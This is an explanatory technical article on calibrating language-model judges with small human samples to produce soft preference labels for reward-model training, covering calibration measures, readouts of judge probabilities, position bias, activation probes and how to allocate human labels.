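# Calibrating language-model judges on small human samples to produce soft preference labels

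## What judge confidence, soft labels and calibration are

A language-model judge is a language model that compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. AI developers use judges to rank models and to produce training data in place of human annotators. For training, developers use a judge's verdicts on many thousands of pairs to train a reward model, which scores responses, and then use those scores to train a chatbot further. A judge can also give a probability with its verdict. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match how often people make the same choice. If a judge is poorly calibrated, developers can correct its probabilities using a fairly small number of human comparisons.

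A preference pair is a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. For example, the prompt might ask for a summary of a forum post, where A is complete but wordy and B is crisp but leaves out a detail. If the judge assigns A a probability of 0.95, that uncorrected figure is the raw probability. The judge's confidence is the probability it gives to whichever response it favours, so it is 0.95 whether the raw probability for A is 0.95 or 0.05. If people agree with the judge on only 80% of the pairs where its confidence is about 0.95, its verdicts may still be useful, but its confidence is too high, because it corresponds to odds of 19 to 1 when the real odds are 4 to 1.

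### Why the judge labels most of the pairs

Human comparisons are slow to collect. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people and language models decide whether the word "they" was singular or plural in a given text. It puts the human pace at one to two hours per 100 items, so a million items would take 10,000 to 20,000 hours. Crowdworkers cost about $41 per 100 items, or about $93 including workers whose answers the researchers had to discard. Comparing two long responses probably takes longer than classifying a pronoun.

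Judge labels cost far less than human labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), each human label in a hate-speech task cost 8.3 US cents, and each label from the model GPT-5.2 cost about 0.1 cents. For preference pairs, Lee, Phatale and colleagues estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024) that a judge cost less than a tenth as much as human annotators at 2023 prices. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that human data was the only source of reliable feedback until models improved. The RLHF Book's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models as unknown, so it is hard to tell from outside how far judges have replaced people.

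A chapter summary from the publisher Manning describes AI feedback as less noisy but more biased than human data. This combination is workable for calibration because a systematic error, such as confidence that is always too high, shows up in a modest number of comparisons. The judge therefore labels every pair, and people label a sample of between a few dozen and a few thousand pairs.

### What a reward model does with a label

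A reward model gives each response a single number, r. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule connecting those numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which the RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* calls the backbone of reward modelling. As Sun, Shen and Ton note, board games and sports have used it since the 1950s to rate players and predict who wins. It sets

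P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the difference m = r(A) − r(B) is the reward margin. The probability depends only on the margin, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a margin of 1.39 gives 0.80 and a margin of 2.94 gives 0.95.

The inverse of the sigmoid converts a probability back into a margin. It is called the logit, or log-odds, and equals log(p / (1 − p)), with natural logarithms here and throughout. The logit of 0.80 is log 4, or 1.39, and the logit of 0.95 is log 19, or 2.94. In the example, training on the judge's 0.95 instead of the 0.80 that people would support therefore pushes the reward model towards a margin more than twice as large as it should be.

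The errors can also compound, because odds multiply along a chain under Bradley-Terry. If A beats B at 4 to 1 and B beats C at 4 to 1, A must beat C at 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. With the inflated odds of 19 to 1 at each step, the same chain gives 361 to 1. Real preferences may not follow this rule, because a single score has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the annotator's taste. The RLHF Book also points out that a winning response was better than the alternative shown beside it, but not necessarily good.

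### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label is a training target of 0 or 1 that marks one response as the winner. The standard training loss for it is −log σ(m), where m is the winner's reward minus the loser's. This loss keeps falling as m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Hard labels train the reward model the same way on a pair that people would split 55 to 45 as on one where everyone agrees.

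A soft label is a target between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that a response is preferred. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines it as an estimate of the true preference probability, obtained either by having several people vote on a pair of responses or directly from a model. If seven out of ten people vote for response A, the label is 0.7. Applying a threshold of 0.5 turns a soft label into a hard one, but the soft label can't be recovered from the hard one. Lee and colleagues got their soft labels from a model. They trained reward models on pairs of probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 because, they argued, these carry more information than the winner alone. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method (2022) was an early use of soft AI labels.

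In the summarisation data that Lee and colleagues used, human annotators agreed with one another 73–77% of the time. Their best judge matched the human label on 78% of pairs, but that figure is not quite comparable because it covers only pairs on which the annotator had marked a strong preference. When annotators disagree this often, a label of 1 overstates the preference on many pairs. A soft label is an improvement only if its value is roughly right.

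### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A judge is calibrated if, among all the pairs where it gives response A probability p of winning, A wins a fraction p of the time. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, writes the condition as P(z = 1 | p̂ = p) ≈ p, where p̂ is the stated probability and z is 1 when the outcome occurs. The condition applies to groups of pairs, so a single pair where the judge gives A a probability of 0.8 and a human chooses B doesn't show whether the judge is calibrated.

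Whether a judge is calibrated also depends on whose choice it is predicting. Suppose each person independently has an 80% chance of choosing A over B. A majority of five people would then choose A about 94% of the time, so a raw probability of 0.95 would be nearly right for the majority's choice but much too high for any one person's. Studies differ in which of these they use, which is easy to miss when comparing their figures.

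The reliability diagram puts the condition on a graph. Sort the pairs into bins by stated probability, then plot each bin's average stated probability on the horizontal axis against the observed win rate on the vertical. A calibrated judge lies on the diagonal. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, gives the numbers for such a plot from 490 pairs, with the probabilities read from the judge's output tokens (the units of text a language model produces):

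| Bin for the probability of A | Average stated probability | Observed win rate of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.98 | 0.61 |

The judge is overconfident in both the first and last rows. In the first, it gives B a probability of 0.97, but B wins 69% of the time. In the last, it gives A a probability of 0.98, but A wins 61% of the time. The middle rows look erratic, but they contain few pairs because most of the predictions fell in the two end bins. The winners come from reference scores released with the dataset, and Landesberg does not present them as direct human votes.

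### Three measures of error

Judges are hard to compare by their diagrams, so researchers reduce each diagram to numbers. In the formulas below, p is the probability the judge assigns to A, y is 1 if people chose A and 0 if they chose B, and N is the number of pairs.

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

Five invented pairs show how they behave:

| Pair | Probability for A | People chose | Confidence | Judge and people agree | Log loss | Squared error |
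|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 0.95 | yes | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | A | 0.95 | yes | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.05 | A | 0.95 | no | 3.00 | 0.9025 |
| 4 | 0.65 | A | 0.65 | yes | 0.43 | 0.1225 |
| 5 | 0.65 | B | 0.65 | no | 1.05 | 0.4225 |
| Average | | | | | 0.92 | 0.29 |

Pair 3, the confident mistake, accounts for almost two thirds of the total on either measure. The judge did worse on both than if it had always answered 0.5, which would have scored 0.69 on log loss and 0.25 on the Brier score. The squared error on a pair is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit and is infinite if the judge gives the winning response a probability of exactly 0. Li therefore clips probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999.

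Both measures are strictly proper, meaning that their expected value is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability. For the Brier score, suppose A wins with true probability q and the judge reports p. The expected squared error is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second is human disagreement, which doesn't depend on p. If q = 0.80, the expected Brier score is 0.1825 for a report of 0.95 and 0.16 for a report of 0.80. The corresponding expected log losses are 0.64 and 0.50.

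Expected calibration error, or ECE, comes straight from the reliability diagram. It sorts pairs into bins by confidence (ten bins of equal width, in Li's version) and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of pairs n(b) in it:

ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × | agreement(b) − confidence(b) |

In the invented data, the bin at 0.95 holds three pairs, and people agree with the judge on two of them, a gap of 0.283. The bin at 0.65 holds two pairs, and they agree on one, a gap of 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.283 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.23. ECE is the easiest of the three measures to explain, but it depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high on small samples.

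Measured ECEs can be about as bad as the one in the opening example. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) compared GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, with human majorities on pairs of summaries. It agreed with the majority on 76% of pairs and had an ECE of 0.196. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was near 0.96. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to state their own confidence and found ECEs from about 0.12 to 0.74. They used JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one, so their results show how well a judge's confidence tracks its correctness, not how well it predicts what people like. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) similarly treats low confidence as a sign of likely error in correctness tasks, but says it may reflect a real difference of taste in preference tasks.

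### Calibration is not discrimination

A judge that agrees with people on 80% of pairs and always reports a confidence of 0.80 is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. But its confidence doesn't distinguish an obvious pair from a near tie, and a reward model trained on its labels would be trained towards the same margin of 1.39 on both. The judge lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to pairs on which people will agree with it than to pairs on which they won't.

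The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen pair on which the judge was right got higher confidence than a randomly chosen pair on which it was wrong, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the summaries, Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4-turbo's token probabilities and the confidence it stated in words had nearly the same ECE (0.196 and 0.194) but very different AUROCs (0.731 and 0.548), a difference that ECE alone would not have shown.

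The five invented pairs show how the measures divide. The table keeps the judge's verdicts and changes only the confidence attached to them:

| Confidence reported | Log loss | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.95 on pairs 1–3, 0.65 on pairs 4–5 | 0.916 | 0.291 | 0.23 |
| Constant: 0.60 on all five | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Corrected: 0.67 on pairs 1–3, 0.50 on pairs 4–5 | 0.659 | 0.233 | 0 |

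ECE cannot distinguish the last two rows. The corrected row scores better on both log loss and the Brier score because it keeps what little ranking ability the judge had. However, a single Brier score mixes ranking and calibration, which Tian and colleagues list as a drawback, and a poor score doesn't show which one is missing. Reporting them separately avoids this problem. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) reports ranking, proper scores and calibration separately, and *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) likewise treats agreement with people and calibration as distinct aims.

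A calibration map is a function, fitted on the human sample, that turns a raw probability into a corrected one. In the opening example, it would turn 0.95 into 0.80. Nearly all such maps are increasing, so they never move a pair with a higher raw probability below one with a lower raw probability. A few hundred human labels can therefore correct the level of a judge's probabilities, but the ranking still has to come from the judge. Landesberg proves that, similarly, a strictly increasing recalibration of judge scores doesn't change which response scores highest.

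The developer first chooses how to get a probability from the judge, since some methods rank pairs much better than others. People then label a small sample of pairs. The developer fits a calibration map on part of this sample and checks the corrected probabilities on labeled pairs not used for fitting. Human annotators can label pairs that remain uncertain after correction, as the budget allows. The corrected probabilities for the other pairs become the soft labels used to train the reward model.

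## Reading a probability from the judge

A calibration map takes one number per pair. A developer can get that number from the probabilities of the judge's output tokens, from repeated verdicts, from a confidence that the judge states in words, or from the judge's internal activations. These readouts can give quite different numbers for the same pair. A map can correct a readout that is always too high, but if the readout gives two different pairs the same number, the map will also give them the same probability.

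### Token probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Lee and colleagues built a prompt from instructions, a forum post, two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the closing words "Preferred Summary=", so that the next token should be "1" or "2". They took the log-probabilities of those two tokens, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, and applied a softmax, which rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1:

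P(response 1 wins) = e^ℓ₁ / (e^ℓ₁ + e^ℓ₂) = σ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)

Suppose the prompt lists the wordy summary A from the opening example before the crisp summary B. The judge gives "1" a log-probability of −0.11 and "2" a log-probability of −3.05, or probabilities of 0.896 and 0.047. The remaining 0.057 is spread over other tokens, such as a space or a line break. The softmax excludes that remainder and gives A a probability of 0.896 / 0.943 = 0.95.

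Ignoring the probability of tokens other than the allowed answers helps some models a lot. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested how well confidence predicts correct answers on seven benchmarks. Dividing by the total probability of the allowed answers raised the average AUROC from 0.54 to 0.75 for Gemma-3-4B but made almost no difference for GLM-4-9B. They retrieved only the 20 most likely tokens and gave any answer missing from that list a probability of zero. In a preference judge, a missing "2" would then give response 1 a probability of 1 and an infinite logit. The lowest probability on the list is a safer substitute than zero, because the missing token's probability can't exceed it.

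The prompt should also force a choice between the two responses, because if the judge can answer "Tie", much of the probability can go to a token that favours neither. Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) allowed ties in *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, and GPT-4o answered "Tie" on about two thirds of 80 pairs.

### Averaging over the two orders

Judges often favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries in each pair, PaLM 2 L, the largest of the three Google models they compared, picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs. The smallest, PaLM 2 XS, did so on 56%. On those pairs, PaLM 2 L picked the first summary 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 XS picked the second 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities.

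In the example, the second run lists B first, so A is now response 2. Suppose "1" gets a log-probability of −1.00 and "2" gets −0.60. The softmax gives A a probability of 0.60, well below the 0.95 from the first run. The developer can average the two probabilities, or average the two logits and convert the result back:

| Quantity averaged | A listed first | B listed first | Average | Probability for A |
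|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.78 |
| Logit | 2.94 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 0.84 |

Averaging logits cancels position bias if position adds a fixed amount b to the logit of whichever response comes first. The two runs then give A logits of s + b and s − b, which average to s. Here s would be 1.67 and b would be 1.27. Averaging probabilities always gives a result at least as close to 0.5 as averaging logits does. But one extreme reading can dominate a logit average. If A gets 0.9999 in one order and 0.20 in the other, the average probability is 0.60 but the average logit corresponds to 0.98, even though the verdict reversed when the order changed.

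With two readings, averaging probabilities and averaging logits always pick the same winner, because two probabilities add up to more than 1 exactly when their logits add up to more than 0. Agreement with people therefore can't show which average is better, but log loss on the human sample can. Averaging probabilities is the safer default for judges that give extreme readings. If all four log-probabilities are stored for each pair, either average can be computed later without rerunning the judge.

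### Judges that reason before the verdict

Many judges write out their reasoning before they choose. Lee and colleagues first had the model explain which summary was better. They then added its explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and read the two token probabilities as before. In one of their sample explanations, the model begins by stating that summary 2 is better, so "2" is almost the only sensible continuation. The token probability then mostly measures whether the verdict matches the explanation, and any doubt about the pair shows up in which explanation the judge happens to write.

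In symbols, the probability that the judge picks A is an average over every explanation r it might write:

P(A) = Σ P(r) × P(A | r)

Suppose 70% of the possible explanations favour A, and the verdict follows the explanation with probability 0.99. Then P(A) = 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.70. If the judge's probability is read after a single explanation, it is either 0.99 or 0.01.

Few studies have directly measured this effect in judges. Xie, Li and colleagues found that asking for reasoning first somewhat raised the probability of the verdict token, which they describe as reduced uncertainty. This increase is an improvement only if people also agree with the verdict more often. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic clamped its reasoning-based labels to keep them away from 0 and 1.

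Sampling several explanations and averaging the results recovers an estimate of the 0.70. The estimate is rough: with ten samples its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. The explanations also have to differ, so the developer must set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, above zero. *Calibrating LLM Judges* used the share of sampled verdicts as the judge's confidence and found calibration worst at a temperature of 0. For most models it was best with ten samples at 0.7. (Jung and colleagues' simulated annotators vary the examples in the prompt instead.)

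Sampling can make the judge's verdicts worse. Lee and colleagues averaged the judge's probabilities over 16 sampled explanations in each order, or 32 runs per pair. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3 and to 72.8% at 1.0. They suspected that more random sampling produced poorer explanations. They didn't report calibration, so the averaged probabilities may still have been better calibrated.

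A developer can save compute by reading the verdict before the judge writes any reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' prompts without worked examples, reasoning raised agreement by between 0 and 1.4 percentage points across summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness, so skipping it loses little on tasks like these. Skipping it may reduce agreement more on pairs where the judge has to check mathematics or code.

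### Stated confidence

Some commercial interfaces return only text. Researchers could read token probabilities from GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o, but newer models may not provide them. A developer should check the documentation for the exact model to see how many tokens the interface returns probabilities for, and whether it still returns them when the model reasons before answering.

If token probabilities aren't available, the judge can state its confidence. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the judge is prompted to give its reasoning, then a verdict, then a score from 0 to 100 for how likely the verdict is to be correct. A verdict for A with a score of 85 becomes a raw probability of 0.85 for A, and a verdict for B with the same score becomes 0.15. The judge still needs to see each pair in both orders. The prompt also includes an instruction to express any doubt while reasoning, which improved calibration.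 For preference labels, it probably makes more sense to ask what share of people would choose the response, because a judge can be confident about which answer is correct and still be wrong about which one people prefer. Stated confidence can also rank pairs much worse than token probabilities do, as it did on Jung and colleagues' summaries.

### Probes on the judge's activations

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights fitted to make a prediction. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, the probe predicts whether the judge's verdict is right. After the judge reasons and gives its verdict, the probe uses a middle layer's activations at the last token. It is trained to minimise the Brier score. The researchers fitted each probe on 4,000 labelled pairs. Half of the pairs had one correct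 and one incorrect answer, and the other half had human preference labels. Fitting the probe doesn't change the judge, and running it takes about a tenth as much computation as sampling ten verdicts.

The table gives ECE for six judges. The first three columns cover human preferences collected on the LM Arena website, which come from the same dataset as the probe's training pairs. The last two cover RewardBench, a separate benchmark of mostly easier pairs. The J1 models are versions of Llama and Qwen fine-tuned as judges.

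| Judge | Stated, preferences | Sampled votes, preferences | Probe, preferences | Stated, RewardBench | Probe, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.038 | 0.145 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.027 | 0.106 |
| J1 Qwen 32B | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.043 | 0.128 |
| J1 Llama 8B | 0.188 | 0.310 | 0.066 | 0.007 | 0.190 |
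| J1 Llama 70B | 0.120 | 0.197 | 0.039 | 0.078 | 0.140 |

On human preferences, the probe had the lowest error for all four Llama judges and came close to sampled votes for the two Qwen judges. But it used 4,000 labels, while the other readouts used none. A fairer test would use the same labels to fit a calibration map to stated confidence, but the study doesn't report that test. Its AUROC figures suggest that such a map would close much of the gap. On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the probe's AUROC was higher than that of stated confidence by 2 points or less (on a scale of 100) for five of seven judges, higher by 5.6 points for one, and lower for one. Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from getting the overall level of its probabilities right, which a map can also do.

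The judges averaged 63% accuracy on the human preferences and 86% on RewardBench. Because the probes were fitted largely on harder pairs, their confidence was too low in the RewardBench columns. The stated scores were overconfident, but this did little harm on RewardBench because the judges were usually right. A calibration map fitted on hard pairs would also give confidence that is too low on easier ones.

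Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, use a probe to predict preferences directly. They run a model over each response separately, take the activations at the last token, and train the probe on 500 labelled pairs to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. The probe then scores the responses in up to 50,000 new pairs, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled as preferred. These are hard labels because the method discards the size of the difference between the scores. A developer who wanted soft labels could feed the difference between the probe's logits for the two responses into a calibration map.

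They trained chatbots on these labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Another language model then compared these chatbots with ones trained directly on human labels. With 500 human labels for each method, the probe did better for four of five chatbots, though by only 0.4 points for one of them. Direct training matched the probe once it had between 1,000 and 2,500 human labels.

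The case for a probe is strongest when the judge can't rank the pairs. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, five models acting as judges matched the human label on 47–51% of pairs, no better than guessing, while the probes reached 57–62%. The set-up may partly explain the judges' result, because Lee and colleagues used an older model, PaLM 2 L, with a separate prompt for each quality and reached 69% on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness with data from the same source. On Nectar, another preference dataset, the judge Qwen 3 14B matched 90% of labels, but GPT-4 produced those labels, so the figure measures only agreement between two models.

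A probe makes better use of human labels than a calibration map when the judge ranks pairs at or near chance, a sensible prompt doesn't fix this, and the developer has access to the model's activations. The judge is likely to rank poorly when the annotators' preferences differ from those of the people whose choices shaped the model. On PRISM, a dataset that records where annotators come from, Galatolo and Beloucif found that preferred and rejected responses were clearly separated in the pretrained model but much less so after alignment training. When the judge already ranks well, a map with one or two parameters needs far fewer labels than a probe with thousands of weights. A developer who uses a probe should keep some labels aside to calibrate its output.

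### Why the probabilities run too high

Written reasoning explains some of the overconfidence, and the way developers train models probably explains more. Suppose 60% of people choose A. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example answers by minimising log loss, which is lowest in expectation when the model gives A a probability of 0.60. Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward instead. If the reward is 1 for matching a person's choice and 0 otherwise, a model that picks A with probability p has an expected reward of 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Penalties for moving too far from the starting model limit this effect. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and with hard labels its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

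Xie, Liu and Yao tested this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three ways on the same data, which covered the seven benchmarks they then used for evaluation. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning.

| Further training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

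They claim in their abstract that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and AUROC fell only under DPO. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence stays the same. That roughly accounts for the GRPO result. Under DPO, ECE fell by 0.046 while accuracy rose by only 0.031, so something else probably changed too. The experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can restore calibration, at least for correct answers to familiar kinds of question. Because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, we can't tell how much that earlier stage harmed calibration. None of the benchmarks measured human preferences.

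The starting model's confidence was also bunched at the extremes. On one set of trivia questions, its confidence was below 0.01 for 21.5% of answers, at least 0.90 for about 69%, and in between for only 9%. Its accuracy was 54%. A calibration map can move the two extreme groups to better values, but any finer ranking must come from small differences within them, such as 0.99 against 0.9999. Developers should therefore store log-probabilities at full precision instead of rounded percentages.

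Confidence also varies with the model and the data. Xie, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4o's average verdict probability was 0.70 on one set of pairs and 0.81 on another. Llama 2 70B averaged 0.91 on the first set, where both responses came from smaller Llama 2 models. The researchers suspect that judges are more confident about text from their own family, but they didn't test Llama 2 70B on responses from other families, so it may be equally confident about those.

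### Freezing the set-up before people label

The developer should fix the prompt, the model version and the readout before collecting human labels, because changing any of them invalidates the map. The readout includes the order swap, the type of average, the sampling temperature and the number of samples. Adding eight worked examples to one of Lee and colleagues' prompts cut agreement with people from 77.4% to 69.8%, so a map fitted before that change would have given probabilities that were too high. Lee and colleagues also warn that the PaLM 2 models available through Google Cloud can change, so a dated model version is safer than a name that always points to the latest release.

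If the developer changes the set-up later, the human labels remain usable because people's choices don't depend on the judge. The developer has to run the new judge on the same pairs and fit a new map. Labels used to choose between prompts or readouts can't also provide a fair test of the final map, so the developer must set some pairs aside before making that choice.

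## Choosing and sizing the human sample

After freezing the judge's set-up, the developer has to decide which pairs people will label and how many people will label each one. Both decisions depend on whether the soft label should predict the choice of one person picked at random or that of a majority.

### One person's choice or the majority's

Suppose 70% of people prefer summary A to summary B. A random person then picks A with probability 0.70. A panel of five picks A whenever at least three members do, which has a probability of

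10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84.

Either number is a correct soft label for its own question, but they train a reward model towards different margins:

| Share of people preferring A | Chance that a majority of five picks A | Margin for one person | Margin for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 2.79 |
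| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.20 | 4.75 |

The majority's margin is about twice as large in every row. It also depends on the size of the panel. With eleven people and a 70% share, the probability rises to 0.92 and the margin to 2.47. If some pairs in a dataset had three annotators and others had five, their majority labels would be on different scales.

One person's choice is a better target for a Bradley-Terry reward model than a majority vote. The RLHF Book defines the model as giving the probability that a judge prefers one item to another in a single comparison. The model also requires the odds of preferring A to C to equal the odds for A over B multiplied by the odds for B over C, and majority votes generally don't satisfy this. Suppose individual choices follow Bradley-Terry, with 70% of people preferring A to B and 70% preferring B to C. Then 84% prefer A to C, and a majority of five picks A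 over C at odds of 33 to 1. Multiplying the majority's odds for A over B and B over C gives only 26 to 1, so no three scores can reproduce all three majority probabilities.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analysed how majority labels affect logistic regression. In their basic model, several people label each item independently, and the probability of a label is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the item's features. A regression on every label recovers the true weights as the data grow, while a regression on majority labels recovers their direction but inflates their size by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of labellers. They also prove that correcting this inflation from the majority labels alone requires knowing both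 the number of labellers and the exact curve that links the weighted sum to the label probability.

Their experiments used image labels. On 108 photographs of two similar bird species, with 39 labels each, regressions on all the labels were better calibrated than regressions on majority votes and made fewer classification errors. The same held for 441 everyday images on which at most 90% of annotators agreed. On the full set of 10,000 images, where annotators were unanimous more than 80% of the time, the two methods hardly differed. Unanimity is much rarer in preference data, so the choice between using all the labels and using majority votes should matter more there.

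Majority labels have an advantage when the assumed curve is wrong. Cheng and colleagues show that extra labellers per item then eventually stop improving the direction estimated from all the labels, but keep improving the majority-vote estimate. A developer who only needs to rank responses could reasonably prefer majority votes for that reason. However, the theory assumes that all labellers apply the same underlying weights, so it doesn't cover people who want different things from a response.

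Training on individual labels doesn't guarantee that a reward model will learn where people disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels with models trained on every annotator's label separately. Even the models trained on all labels gave contested pairs reward margins similar to those of high-agreement pairs. Soft labels may have the same problem, because training on several hard labels for one pair is equivalent to training on one soft label set to their average.

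Whether to poll people depends partly on whether the task has a right answer. In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) recommend scoring a classifier against the true answers if the task has an objective answer and a mistake does equal harm on obvious and borderline items. Otherwise, they recommend scoring it against one rater at a time and averaging the scores. They write about evaluation, but the distinction also applies to training. If only one of two solutions to a mathematics problem is correct, the developer should check the solutions instead of polling people. If two summaries differ in tone, the developer needs to know how people's preferences split, such as 70/30.

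### One label per pair

A judge may report the same confidence, say 0.95, on a group of pairs. To correct that figure, the calibration map must use the rate at which people agree with the judge across the group. Agreement will differ from pair to pair, and 90% of people may side with the judge on one and 60% on another. Let q be a pair's true agreement rate, t the variance of q across the group, and s the label noise, q(1 − q), averaged over the group.

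Suppose people give N labels in total, with m on each pair, so they cover N/m pairs. (Here m counts labels and is not the reward margin.) The average of the m labels on a randomly drawn pair has variance t + s/m. Extra labels reduce the noise on that pair, but they can't make it more typical of the group. Dividing by the number of pairs gives the variance of the estimated agreement rate:

(t + s/m) ÷ (N/m) = (m t + s) / N

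This increases with m whenever t is above zero, so one label per pair is best for fitting the map. The table shows an example with t = 0.02 and s = 0.1675. The sum of t and s always equals the average agreement rate times one minus that rate, so the average here is 0.75. The rates of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.14.

| Labels per pair | Pairs covered by 300 labels | Standard error | Labels needed for a standard error of 0.025 |
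|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0.025 | 300 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.026 | 332 |
| 5 | 60 | 0.030 | 428 |
| 10 | 30 | 0.035 | 588 |

A developer who collects five labels per pair needs 43% more labels for the same precision. The increase depends on how much agreement rates vary between pairs. If every pair in the group had the same rate, t would be zero and the allocation wouldn't matter. Every repeated label would be wasted if people were unanimous on every pair, because s would be zero.

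Studies of other annotation tasks support spreading labels over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) simulated repeated evaluations with a fixed annotation budget. Rating n documents once each consistently produced more stable rankings than rating n/2 documents twice each. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicted the votes of annotator panels on three datasets of emotion labels. Spreading the budget evenly over items beat concentrating it in all 15 budget settings tested, and the difference was significant in 14. The first additional vote on an item reduced log loss by 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the dataset, and the next by 0.07 to 0.22. The paper presents these findings as specific to its datasets.

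The formula also assumes that each label comes from a different, independently chosen person. In practice, a few annotators often label everything, so their personal tastes affect the whole sample. Suppose the rate of agreement with the judge has a standard deviation of 0.10 across annotators. With 300 labels, the standard error rises from 0.025 to about 0.030 if there are 30 annotators, and to about 0.063 if there are three. Recruiting more annotators can therefore matter more than choosing the right number of labels per pair.

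### When repeated labels are worth buying

A second label per pair can be worthwhile when new pairs are expensive, for example when specialists have to write the prompts. With the values of t and s above, two labels per pair are better than one if preparing a new pair costs more than about a quarter as much as a label. For ordinary chatbot data, preparing a new pair takes only a few model calls, so one label remains the better choice.

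Repeated labels are also the only way to measure human disagreement directly. Two people disagree about a pair with probability 2q(1 − q), so s is half the disagreement rate. In the example, two people would disagree on 33.5% of pairs, and double-labelling 100 pairs would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 23–27% of summary pairs, which puts s between about 0.115 and 0.135 across that dataset. From s and t, the developer can tell how much the judge could still gain from ranking pairs better within a group. If t is close to zero, the pairs in the group are nearly alike, and finer ranking would add little.

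Some projects need a dependable answer for each pair, and the vote share of a small panel is too rough for that. Liu (2023), in *The Importance of Human-Labeled Data in the Era of LLMs*, gives the example of six reviewers who split four to two, for a vote share of 67% with a standard error of 19 percentage points. A calibration map avoids the problem by pooling labels from many pairs with similar raw probabilities.

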